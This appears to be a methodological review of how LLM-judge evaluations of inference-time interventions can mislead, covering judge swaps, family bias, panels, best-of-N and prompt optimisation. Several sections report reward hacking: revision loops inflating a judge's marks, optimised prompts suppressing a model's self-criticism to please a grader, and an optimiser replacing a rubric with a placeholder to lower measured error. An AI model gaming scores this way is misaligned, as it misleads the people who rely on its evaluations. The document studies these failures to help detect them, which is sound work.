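Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested how far one can trust a conclusion that a second judge confirms. They fixed their hypotheses, judging prompt and analysis before collecting the verdicts. They used 4,000 Arena comparisons and the visitors' votes on them, covering nine systems in 33 pairings. Five judges compared the answers in both orders, and a system won only if the judge chose it both times.

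Han and Kim ranked the nine systems by each judge's verdicts and compared the result with the voters' ranking, using Kendall's rank correlation:

(pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Nine systems form 36 pairs, so a judge that reverses two of them scores (34 − 2) ÷ 36, or 0.89. For the 23 pairs in which the voters had a statistically significant favourite, Han and Kim also counted how often each judge reached a significant conclusion and how often that conclusion matched the voters'.

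| Judge | Kappa with votes | Rank correlation | Conclusions on 23 pairings | Matching the voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 14 | 7 |

The median rank correlation was 0.67, though Han and Kim had predicted it would be above 0.8. They based their prediction on the common view that judges that disagree with people about single answers still rank systems much as people do. Luna put 15 of the 36 pairs in the opposite order from the voters.

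They then required two judges from different developers to agree, using the three low-cost models (Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna). On average, 90% of the confirmed conclusions matched the voters', compared with 80% of those from a single judge. All the improvement came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Haiku and Flash-Lite gained nothing by confirming each other, because they were right on the same 22 pairings and wrong on the same one. When either was paired with Luna, seven of the eight shared conclusions were right. The other 15 pairings had no confirmed conclusion, so only 35% of pairings had a result.

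A developer without human votes can't tell these situations apart, because agreement between Haiku and Flash-Lite looks the same as agreement between Haiku and Luna. Collecting more verdicts doesn't help much if the judge is poorly aligned. With 25 verdicts, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably reproduced the voters' choice on 22 of the 23 pairings. Luna failed to do so on 16 pairings at every sample size tested, up to 100.

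The study has several limits. Each battle has one visitor's vote from 2025, which records a preference, not whether an answer was correct. In battles where none of the three low-cost judges called a tie, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. The judges may share a bias, but the voter may also have made an odd choice that any competent judge would reject. The cross-developer test used one small model per developer, so it doesn't show how well larger judges confirm each other. Luna ran with reasoning switched off, which may explain its poor results, and the benefit of confirmation depends entirely on Luna. Han and Kim also dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing some results, and they say the reasons were logistical.

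### Do judges favour their own family?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality warrants. Family preference is the same tendency towards other models from the judge's developer. Arena (2026) reported in *Self-Preference of AI Judges* that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. According to Han and Kim, twelve models judged 1,460 English battles in the analysis, and most also favoured models from their own developer.

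A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and found that stronger models preferred their own answers mainly because those answers were objectively better. A judge may also accept its own wrong answer because it can't solve the question, in which case it would accept the same mistake from another model. When Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, only 51% of earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant.

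Some partiality seems to remain. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' ratings with human ones and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own outputs. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured family preference with judges from four open model families. Each judge rated answers from all four families to 194 prompts. The answers from a judge's own family came from a model of a different size, so no judge rated its own answers.

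Their numbers show how easily quality can be mistaken for bias. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available wins and the other families' answers 46.0% on average, an apparent bias of 16 points. But the other three judges also rated Qwen highly, at 54.4%, so the Qwen judge favored its own family by only 7.6 points. For Yi, a weaker family, the first method shows no bias, because the Yi judge gave its own family 49.7% and the others 50.1%. But the other judges gave Yi only 42.1%, so the Yi judge also favored its own family by 7.6 points.

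Measured this way, judges from all four model families favoured answers from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points and by 6.7 on average. When Awuni and colleagues used blind human labels for a subset of the answers to control for quality, the effect stayed about the same. However, the models date from 2024 and chose a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, so newer judges may behave differently.

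Familiarity is one likely cause of this preference. Awuni and colleagues measured the probability each judge assigned to the text it was reading. A typical token from the judge's own family was about twice as probable as one from another family. When they added this measure to their statistical model, the family effect fell by 61%, though this doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference.

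Han and Kim compared judges with voters. Opus scored Anthropic's systems 10 points higher than voters did, and Flash-Lite scored Google's 16 points higher. The Flash-Lite gap may partly come from noise in individual votes. Voters already ranked Google's systems near the top, and a judge that agrees with voters but varies less than single votes do will give those systems wider winning margins. Haiku, an Anthropic model, also scored Google's systems higher than voters did and Anthropic's lower. Noise can't explain the Opus gap in the same way, because voters ranked the three Anthropic systems last.

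### When both answers come from the same model

A test of a cheap intervention usually compares a model with and without it, so any fixed bonus the judge gives the model's family goes to both answers and cancels out in a direct comparison. The bonus doesn't cancel completely when the developer compares each version with the same baseline and subtracts the win rates. Suppose the unbiased win rates are 24% and 29%, and the judge's family preference adds 0.5 to the log-odds of each. The measured win rates are then about 34% and 40%, so a five-point gain appears as six points.

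The larger problem is that the bonus may not be fixed. If judges reward familiar text, an intervention changes the bonus when it makes the answers more or less familiar to the judge. Worked examples written by GPT-4o may lead a Llama model to write more like GPT-4o, which would raise the new answers' scores from a GPT judge. If the Llama model is itself the judge, it may instead favor the untreated answers, because they are closer to its usual style. Mixing in another model's next-word probabilities raises the same concern, because the new answers then come partly from a different model family.

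With an open-weight judge, the developer can calculate the average log-probability that the judge assigns to each set of answers. If the new answers are clearly more predictable to that judge, the developer should look for a second judge for which they aren't. Rewording the answers is less dependable. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but that the preference returned when they removed differences in style more thoroughly.

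A judge's general preferences may matter more than any bias towards its own model family. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) trained models to have different characters and used them to score the same stories. The judge's character shifted the scores, but judges favoured stories from their own family or character only slightly. If an intervention changes features that the judge prefers, those preferences will still affect a comparison of the model before and after the intervention.

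### LARA under two scoring systems

A change of scorer can confirm one claim about an intervention and undermine another. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, introduced LARA, a method for making best-of-N sampling safer. One scoring model gives each candidate answer a reward *r* for helpfulness and another gives it a cost *c* for harmfulness. The system keeps the answer with the highest value of

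*r* − λ*c*

where λ sets how much harmfulness counts. Suppose answer A has a reward of 5 and a cost of 3, while B has a reward of 4 and a cost of −2. With λ at 0, A wins by 5 to 4. With λ at 0.6, B wins by 5.2 to 3.2. LARA uses a small set of prompts to find the λ that keeps the average cost within a chosen limit while giving up as little helpfulness as possible.

Chittepu and colleagues applied this to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had received only basic instruction training. They compared it with Safe-RLHF and SafeDPO, two methods that train helpfulness and safety into the weights. A separate pair of reward and cost models scored the answers to 1,024 prompts, and GPT-4o-mini then rated helpfulness and harmlessness from 1 to 10.

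| Question | Reward and cost models | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Which method had the best balance? | Safe-RLHF | Safe-RLHF |
| How did best-of-N with LARA compare with SafeDPO? | More helpful, with competitive harmlessness | Comparable |
| Did λ matter? | Yes: very harmful answers at 0, less helpful ones at 2.0 | Hardly |

Safe-RLHF still ranked first, and best-of-N performed about as well as SafeDPO under both scoring systems, although best-of-N lost its lead in helpfulness. λ's effect disappeared, which is more serious because choosing λ is what LARA adds. Ordinary best-of-N is LARA with λ set to 0, so GPT-4o-mini's ratings give little reason to think LARA improved on it.

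Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini is at fault. Across all the methods, its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. They conclude that both of its ratings reflected a single impression of quality, and recommend the reward and cost models for judging the trade-off. That is plausible, since Feuer and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ratings on separate criteria also moved together. But a low correlation between two scores does not show that either is accurate. The reward and cost models also come from PKU-Alignment, whose code Chittepu and colleagues used to train the models that selected the answers, so both pairs of models may favor the same kinds of answers. A third judge with a strict checklist of harms could help show which explanation is right.

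The scale and the instructions changed along with the scorer, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of changing the judge either. A developer who sees such a split should report the two results separately and claim only what held in both.

### Do stronger judges help?

Stronger judges make fewer obvious errors. Yang, Hou and Yang compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax as judges of fixed answers with human labels. On LLMBar, which has 419 deliberately tricky pairs of answers, accuracy rose from 46% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 68% for the largest. Reversing the order of the answers changed 32% of the verdicts from the smallest Qwen3 model, but only 12–15% of those from the MiniMax models.

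The benefit varied by task. On PandaLM, a set of more ordinary comparisons, the largest Qwen3 model was slightly less accurate than the smallest (76.9% against 77.9%). Successive MiniMax releases never differed significantly, and no judge came first on all four datasets. A developer should therefore choose a judge for its record on similar questions rather than its size or release date.

A stronger judge isn't necessarily more impartial or more likely to agree with users. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared 20 models using answers of equal quality and found that the stronger ones often showed more self-preference. In Han and Kim's study, Opus and Sonnet agreed with voters less than the cheaper Haiku did. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation, but they can't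 test this with their data. If so, an intervention that improves accuracy might pass with Opus as the judge and fail with Haiku.

### Do panels of judges solve the problem?

The argument for panels dates to Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right about 90% of the time. Verga and colleagues found in 2024 that panels of small, varied models outperformed a single large judge on six datasets.

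Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested the assumption that judges make independent errors, using nine judges from seven developers. On three datasets, the judges answered questions about inference, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and the label chosen by the majority of 100 human annotators counted as correct. On the fourth, RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two answers. Kohli also simulated how accurate the panel would have been if the judges' errors had been independent.

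| Dataset | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Panel with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

A formula from survey statistics converts the shared errors into an effective number of votes:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. On MNLI, φ was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine judges gave the same label, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Difficult items explain only a small part of the shortfall.

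Using judges from different developers helped little. The errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.60, higher than for either pair of judges from the same developer (about 0.44). Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation. Collecting several votes from a single judge also helped little. Yang, Hou and Yang found that the smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

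Kohli's comparison with the best judge is somewhat unfair to panels, because nobody can identify that judge without the correct labels. The average judge scored about 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel was better than a judge picked at random. Han and Kim's five-judge majority had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the voters, also below the best judges but above the median. Kohli also tested only tasks with fixed choices, and judges' errors may be less correlated on open-ended writing.

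Averaging the scores of a panel of judges doesn't remove a bias they all share. Each judge's estimate is the true gain plus the shared bias plus a bias of its own. Suppose the shared bias is 3 points and the individual biases have a standard deviation of 4. Averaging nine judges reduces the individual part to a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, but the shared bias is still 3. *CARE* (2026) lists verbosity and stylistic preferences among the causes of shared error, and warns that a majority vote can amplify the mistakes.

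A change of judge is a better test when the judges have different biases about the feature that the intervention changes. In *Judging the Judges*, the Gemini judges favoured padded answers and Claude favoured concise ones, so switching from Gemini to Claude would expose a gain that came from padding. The switch probably would not expose a gain that came from markdown, which both strongly favoured.

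### Reading the result

A failed swap shows that the evidence for the gain depends on the choice of judge, not that the intervention is useless. The first judge may have rewarded a quirk, but the second may also be weak, as Luna was, or may apply different criteria. The developer should read the pairs on which the judges disagree most strongly. If the first judge keeps citing thoroughness and the new answers contain no extra facts, the gain was probably false. If the second judge misses corrected errors, its verdict deserves less weight. Matching totals don't prove that the judges agree, since Yorke's judge substitutions changed more than a third of outcomes, in one case with almost no change in the total.

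If the gain survives a change of judge, that rules out a preference peculiar to the first judge. It is stronger evidence of a real improvement if the second judge would have caught the first one's mistakes. Suppose that half of all interventions tried are real improvements, and that a judge approves 80% of the real ones and 20% of the useless ones. After one approval, the chance that the improvement is real is 80%. Approval from a second judge with the same accuracy and independent errors would raise it to 94%. But if the second judge approves 90% of the real improvements and 80% of the useless interventions that the first judge approved, the chance rises only to 82%.

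Agreement among many judges is also weak evidence about what a particular reader will like. Han and Kim report that in Arena's September analysis, the voter agreed with the verdict in only 60.6% of battles where all twelve judges chose the same answer. Some of the disagreement is noise in single votes. Separating that noise from a bias the judges share requires new human labels, preferably several for each pair.

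## Can the judge still be trusted if its scores helped build the intervention?

Many cheap interventions use a judge's scores to produce the answers. Best-of-N sampling keeps the answer with the highest score, some forms of self-revision keep a rewrite only if it raises the score, and a prompt optimiser keeps the prompt that scores best. If the developer then measures the result with the same judge, part of the judged gain will come from the judge's mistakes, because the selection favoured answers that this judge overrates.

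### Why selection inflates the score

Suppose a model writes four answers to a question, and each deserves 7 out of 10. The judge scores them 6.2, 6.9, 7.1 and 7.8. Its average is correct, but best-of-4 selects the answer scored 7.8, so the judged gain over a random pick is 0.8 points even though the selected answer is no better than the others. Repeating the judging may not expose this, since the judge may overrate that answer every time for its confident tone. A judge without that weakness would give it about 7.

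Usually the answers do differ in quality, and selection then produces a real gain and a false one together. If quality and the judge's error vary independently and both follow a bell curve, then

real share of the judged gain = σ*Q*² ÷ (σ*Q*² + σ*E*²)

Here σ*Q* is the standard deviation of quality among the answers to one question, and σ*E* is the standard deviation of the judge's error. If both are 0.5 points, best-of-16 raises the judge's score by about 1.25 points on average and true quality by about 0.62. Selection still helps, but the judge's score overstates the gain about twofold.

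### Revision with the judge in the conversation

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) compared a model judge's scores with people's scores as essays were repeatedly revised. They used 23 personal essays written for college applications. In each of five rounds, the judge gave the current essay written feedback and marks from 1 to 10, and a second copy of the same model, the author, used that feedback to rewrite it. Both copies had a rubric covering grammar, depth, detail and style, plus an overall mark. The experiment was run with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The author and the judge could each see either one or three earlier rounds, which gave four series of revisions per essay for each model.

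They then paid 23 people to mark the essays with the same rubric. All were native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject. Each essay received marks from three of them, and nobody saw two versions from the same series. The same model also marked each essay separately, without the conversation that produced it.

GPT-3.5's marks for the original essays were close to the human marks. During revision, its marks rose well above the human marks, and they stayed high in the last round, when the human marks fell. Pan and colleagues use the term in-context reward hacking for cases where repeated revision, without any training, raises the judge's score while the quality people see stays flat or falls. Grammar and punctuation was the only part of the rubric on which the human and GPT-3.5 marks both kept rising.

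When GPT-3.5 marked the essays without the conversation, its marks stayed close to the human ones, so the conversation seems to have caused the inflation. The gap between the judge's marks and the human marks was clear when author and judge were given the same history, and wider with three shared rounds than with one. When one was given a single round and the other three, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The amount of history can't explain this, because these pairs had more history in total than the pair given one round each.

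Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and the judge misread the rubric in the same way because they are the same model. That can't be the whole explanation, because the judge without the history was also the same model and did not inflate its marks. The judge with the history may also be giving the essay credit for including a change it had just requested.

GPT-4 showed a weaker effect. Its marks for the middle rounds were above the human marks, but the human marks rose towards the end instead of falling. The study covers only one kind of writing and two models from 2023. It also used only 23 essays, so a real gap could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

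The developer can test the gain by having the judge evaluate the first and last drafts again in a new conversation. The judge gets the rubric and the two drafts in random order, without the feedback or the drafts in between. If the gain shrinks, seeing that history produced part of it.

### When a fresh context is not enough

A model can overrate its own revisions even when it sees only the latest draft or feedback at each step. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied six models that revised their own work this way for up to ten rounds. However, the procedure kept a revision only if the model scored it better than the previous draft, so every round selected for errors in the model's own scoring.

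Self-bias here means the average score a model gave its own outputs minus the true score. In the main test, the models translated Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English. A perfect translation scored 0, and each minor error took off one point and each major error five, down to a minimum of −25. Most of the work used an automatic comparison with a reference translation in place of the true score.

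Translation quality did not improve over the ten rounds, but GPT-4 and Gemini gave their own translations better and better scores. A graduate student who scored samples of the Yoruba translations from before and after found no measurable improvement either. Measured against the student's scores, GPT-4's self-bias grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6 and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9.

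One Yoruba sentence described mice that were no longer diabetic. GPT-4 first translated it as saying that the mice had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored that translation −11. After two revisions, GPT-4's translation read "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes". The human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now gave the translation 0, a perfect score.

Revision did make the translations more fluent and easier to understand, according to a separate automatic measure. In another task, the models had to write a passage that used about 30 given concepts. GPT-3.5 used all of them in about 2% of its first attempts and in about 20% by the fifth round, after which it stopped improving. The models' own estimates of their coverage rose much faster. Revision may have helped more in this task because a missing word is easier to spot than a mistranslation.

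Xu and colleagues found that larger model size and accurate outside feedback both reduced the bias. The self-bias of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 levelled off after the fifth round, while that of the 7- and 13-billion versions kept growing. The outside feedback came from a separate model that had the reference translation. It told the translator where each error was, what type it was and how serious, but not how to correct it. With this feedback, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini all improved steadily, and the human score for the sentence about the mice rose from −11 to −1 in two revisions. Because the separate model had the reference translation, this doesn't show that feedback from an ordinary second judge would work as well.

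### Best-of-N sampling

The bias also grew when a model sampled several translations and kept the one it scored highest. In Xu and colleagues' test on Yoruba, the self-bias of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 rose from 8.75 points with one sample to 20.9 with 32.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured the effect using programs, whose correctness can be checked with hidden unit tests. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, wrote 16 solutions to each of 120 problems and then judged its own solutions.

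| | One solution | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts the chosen solution | 47% | 88% |
| The chosen solution passes the unit tests | 27% | 29% |

Almost all of the 41-point judged gain was false. When the larger Qwen3-8B chose from the same solutions, its acceptance rate was still 37.8 points above the true pass rate. Telling Qwen3-8B to write its own solution before assessing the others cut the gap to 22.7 points. The same instruction widened the small judge's gap from 58.8 to 63.7 points, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

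Zhou also derives a limit on how far such a judge can overstate accuracy. A judge that accepts every answer has a pass rate of 100%, so the overstatement can't exceed 100% minus the true accuracy. If 95% of a model's answers are right, the judge can overstate its accuracy by at most five points. The possible overstatement is therefore largest on tasks the model often gets wrong.

Selecting answers by an inflated score doesn't necessarily make them worse. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, choosing from up to 32 answers per question. In 59 of the 65 model-task combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers was at least as accurate as the average answer. The six exceptions were all on one programming task. On that task, one reward model's picks were most accurate when it chose from two answers, and 5.9 points less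 accurate when it chose from 32. Three others did worse than a random pick even with two answers to choose from, and were up to 17.1 points below it with 32.

More samples can hurt because they shift the selection towards the most extreme scores. The chance that the highest of N scores falls in the judge's top 1% is

1 − 0.99^N

This is about 4% for N = 4 and 47% for N = 64. Best-of-64 therefore depends heavily on the quality of the highest-scoring answers, and a judge's average accuracy reveals little about them. Gui and colleagues work out how different kinds of error affect the chosen answer. If the errors follow a bell curve and are independent of quality, more samples keep helping. If large errors are somewhat more common than in a bell curve, the chosen answer's quality levels off but stays above that of a random answer. The highest scores come mostly from errors only if extreme errors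 are much more common, and quality then falls back towards that of a random answer. If the judge's errors are largest on bad answers, the chosen answer can end up worse than a random one.

Researchers had already observed this rise and fall in 2023, according to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this pattern to define reward hacking, which occurs once true quality falls while the score used for selection keeps rising.

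A developer who has some questions with known answers can find a safe N by plotting accuracy against N. Gui and colleagues used half of their data to choose a limit on N and the other half to test it. Compared with always using 32 answers, the limit raised accuracy by 0.9 points on average, and by 9.2 points in the six bad combinations.

A judge's general record is a poor guide to how well it will select. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 Arena prompts and compared its picks with reference scores:

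recovery = (quality of judge's pick − random pick) ÷ (best answer − random pick)

GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, but its recovery was only 21.1%. Most of the correlation came from prompts on which all the answers were good or all were bad, which doesn't help choose between them. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and GPT-5 gave two answers the same score in about two-thirds of comparisons. Asking it to choose directly between two answers raised recovery to 61.2%, although Landesberg did not find this advantage in a stricter test with four answers.

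*Time to REFLECT* (2026) also reports that judges of research agents are less accurate when they pick the one sound result from a group than when they compare it with a single flawed one. Some of that drop is expected, since each extra alternative is another chance to make a mistake.

### Prompt optimisation

A prompt optimiser has one model propose changes to a prompt, scores the answers that result, and keeps the changes that raise the score. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) ran an optimiser called GEPA with deliberately flawed scoring rules. In one task, a model had to connect two words through a chain of common phrases and then list possible faults in its own chain. The grader saw the whole reply, including the list of faults, so admitting a fault could lower the score, and an optimised prompt could raise it by discouraging the model from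 criticising itself.

Across three such tasks, the optimised score rose while a separate measure of what the researchers wanted generally fell. When another model deleted the prompt lines that exploited the grader, the optimised score dropped and the separate measure recovered. Biddulph and Carroll had told the optimiser to look for exploits in these runs, so the results don't show how often it would find them unprompted. It is still useful to read an optimised prompt before using it, since the lines that exploited the grader were usually in plain English. In rare cases, a prompt caused the same behaviour indirectly, and a reader might miss that.

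A search can also exploit faults in the program around the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an optimiser that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to human ones. The optimiser replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing ratings, and the program recorded each missing rating as a 3 out of 5. Because 3 was near the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program selected the placeholder as the best version. Reading a few of the judge's replies would have exposed the fault.

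Other gains from prompt optimisation have carried over to a new judge. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for Swiss law exam questions using either Qwen3-32B or the stricter DeepSeek-V3 as judge. They used 60 questions to generate feedback, 240 to choose the prompt and 2,541 to test it. The table shows how many points out of 100 each tuned prompt gained over the benchmark's own prompt.

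| Model answering | Scored by Qwen: tuned with Qwen | Scored by Qwen: tuned with DeepSeek | Scored by DeepSeek: tuned with DeepSeek | Scored by DeepSeek: tuned with Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.45 | 2.31 | 3.40 | 7.17 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.20 | 1.00 | 2.79 | 3.50 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.51 | 3.21 | 4.72 | 3.92 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.74 | 5.77 | 5.97 | 12.06 |

All eight prompts also improved scores under the judge that was not used to tune them. When Qwen was the judge, the Qwen-tuned prompts always did better than the DeepSeek-tuned ones, as expected if they were partly fitted to Qwen. But they also did better for three of the four models when DeepSeek was the judge, so Qwen's feedback may just have produced better prompts.

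Elganayni and colleagues credit Qwen's leniency. DeepSeek's feedback led to narrow rules, such as which article of the criminal code to apply in a defamation case, while Qwen's led to general advice on structure. The study used only two judges, so some other difference between them could be responsible. No humans graded the new answers either, so a preference shared by both judges could explain part of the gains.

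Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, compared their optimiser with a rival. Their prompts led by 0.18 points on a five-point scale when the final judge was Llama 3.3, which they had also used in tuning. When four other judges scored the same saved answers, the lead was between 0.09 and 0.20. In a blind test on 20 pairs of answers, human raters agreed with Llama's preference 87% of the time on average. But both optimisers had tuned their prompts with an LLM judge, so the lead would not reveal any score inflation common to both.

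In Wu and colleagues' tests on questions with known answers, tuning by a judge worked worse on the task where the judge was less accurate. On a set of geometry puzzles, Llama 3.3 identified the correct one of two conflicting answers only 59% of the time, and the prompt it selected was 11.4 points less accurate than one selected using the known answers. The difference was small on an object-tracking task, where Llama 3.3 was right 89% of the time. A judge used for tuning therefore needs to be checked on pairs with a known winner, as does the second judge in a swap.

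A gain can also carry over to new questions. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a prompt selected on 24 tasks raised the score from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 tasks about unfamiliar topics, a smaller gain than on the original 24. However, both results used the same scoring rule, and testing on new questions corrects only for luck on the original tasks, not for faults in that rule.

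### Separate prompts, separate judges and one final test

The remedy is to hold back a second judge as well as the final prompts. The developer chooses this judge before tuning starts and uses it only once, in the final run on those prompts. Before that run, the developer also settles everything that affects the answers, including the number of samples and rounds of revision. Both judges then score the final answers in fresh contexts.

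Scoring the final answers with both judges shows where a gain was lost. Suppose the win rate rose by these amounts:

| | Tuning judge | Held-out judge |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning prompts | 12 points | Not used |
| Final prompts | 8 points | 3 points |

The four points lost on the new prompts were probably due to luck in the selection, and the five lost with the new judge were probably due to preferences specific to the first judge. The three-point gain is the result to report, with its margin of error.

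As with panels, that figure can still include errors that both judges share. If the task has checkable answers, testing against them is a better final check than using another model.

A judge is held out only if its scores influenced no decision about the intervention. It becomes a tuning judge if you use its scores to pick a worked example, decide when to stop revising or drop a weak variant. It also becomes one if you edit the prompt after a disappointing final result, so the next version needs a different judge and new test prompts.

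With best-of-N, the judge that selects the answers remains part of the system. The held-out judge should compare the selected answer with one picked at random from the same batch. If the comparison shows no difference, the extra samples have probably only raised the first judge's score.

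## Do people also prefer the new answers?

A held-out judge can share the tuning judge's mistakes. Two of Han and Kim's judges, for example, agreed with each other on a pairing that Arena's voters had decided the other way. A human replication repeats the comparison with people who do not know which answer came from the intervention. A developer may be able to afford only a few hundred human verdicts, but that is enough to check a large gain, and a statistical method can combine them with the judge's verdicts. People also misjudge answers, sometimes in the same way as the judge.

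### Designing the comparison

The prompts have to be fresh. The final prompts set aside for the held-out judge work well because the developer can compare human and model verdicts on the same answers.

Raters read the two answers side by side, in random order, after the same clean-up used to hide their source from a judge. Random order matters for people too, since Wu and Aji (2023) found in *Style Over Substance* that their expert raters favoured the answer shown second. In a double-blind study, the staff who deal with the raters don't know which answer is new either, so they can't reveal it.

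Raters also need to be able to call a tie. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that forced choices cannot reveal how many people had no preference. Suppose 30% of raters prefer the new answer, 20% prefer the old one and 50% have no preference. If raters can call a tie, and each tie counts as half a win, the new answer's win rate is 55%. If the undecided raters have to choose and split in the same proportions as the others, the win rate is 60%, the same as if 60% of all raters had preferred the new answer and 40% the old one.

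Asking about accuracy and overall preference separately can reveal that people enjoy the new answers more but notice more errors in them. The form might ask "Which answer is more accurate?", with "can't tell" as an option, and then "Which answer would you rather have received?"

Several people should judge each prompt, since one verdict may reflect a slip or an unusual taste. However, extra raters add less precision than extra prompts. Suppose two people's votes on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3. One rater on each of 200 prompts gives a margin of error of about 6.9 points, and three raters on each give 5.1. Collecting the same 600 votes on 600 different prompts would give 4.0. Repeated votes also measure how much people agree, and the developer should keep them separate instead of merging them into one label per prompt. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when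 raters disagree, comparing a judge with their pooled label often makes the judge appear to match or surpass people.

The developer should fix the sample size in advance, because checking after each fifth of the votes and stopping at the first significant result raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. With one vote per prompt and no ties, 200 prompts are enough to detect a true win rate of 60% about 80% of the time. Detecting a true win rate of 55% as reliably takes about 780.

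### Two published checks

In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to rewrite other models' answers. Like MetaSteer, Aligner leaves the original model's weights unchanged but requires some training. In the routine evaluation, GPT-4 judged each pair of answers and explained its reasoning, and annotators then verified the verdict. This is a weak check because annotators who have just read a plausible explanation may accept it.

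Ji, Chen and colleagues added a double-blind comparison, partly to address the concern that GPT-4 favoured longer answers. The table shows the rewritten answers' percentage of wins minus their percentage of losses. A figure of 14 corresponds to a win rate of 57%.

| Original model | Helpfulness: GPT-4 | Helpfulness: people | Harmlessness: GPT-4 | Harmlessness: people | Honesty: GPT-4 | Honesty: people |
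|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.5 | 14.0 | 29.2 | 25.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 21.3 | 23.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Alpaca-7B | 22.6 | 23.5 | 65.3 | 62.2 | 11.3 | 11.5 |
| Beaver-7B | 7.8 | 6.8 | 7.6 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 7.8 |

People's ratings never differed from GPT-4's by more than 3.8 points, and every gain remained when people judged the answers. This alone doesn't rule out an effect of length, since people may also favour longer answers. Aligner lengthened GPT-4's answers by about 60% on average, but it shortened Llama-2-70B-Chat's by about a quarter. People still found the rewritten Llama answers more helpful, so a preference for longer answers can't explain that gain, assuming the length figures apply to the version of Aligner that people rated.

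The evidence for the small gains is weaker because the results have no margins of error. GPT-4's helpfulness and harmlessness figures match its main results on HarmfulQA, a collection of harmful requests from which Ji, Chen and colleagues sampled 700. Even if people compared all 700 pairs, each net gain would have a margin of error of up to 7.4 points, so Beaver's 6.8-point gain in helpfulness could be noise. Results on harmful requests are also weak evidence of whether people prefer the rewritten answers when the questions are ordinary.

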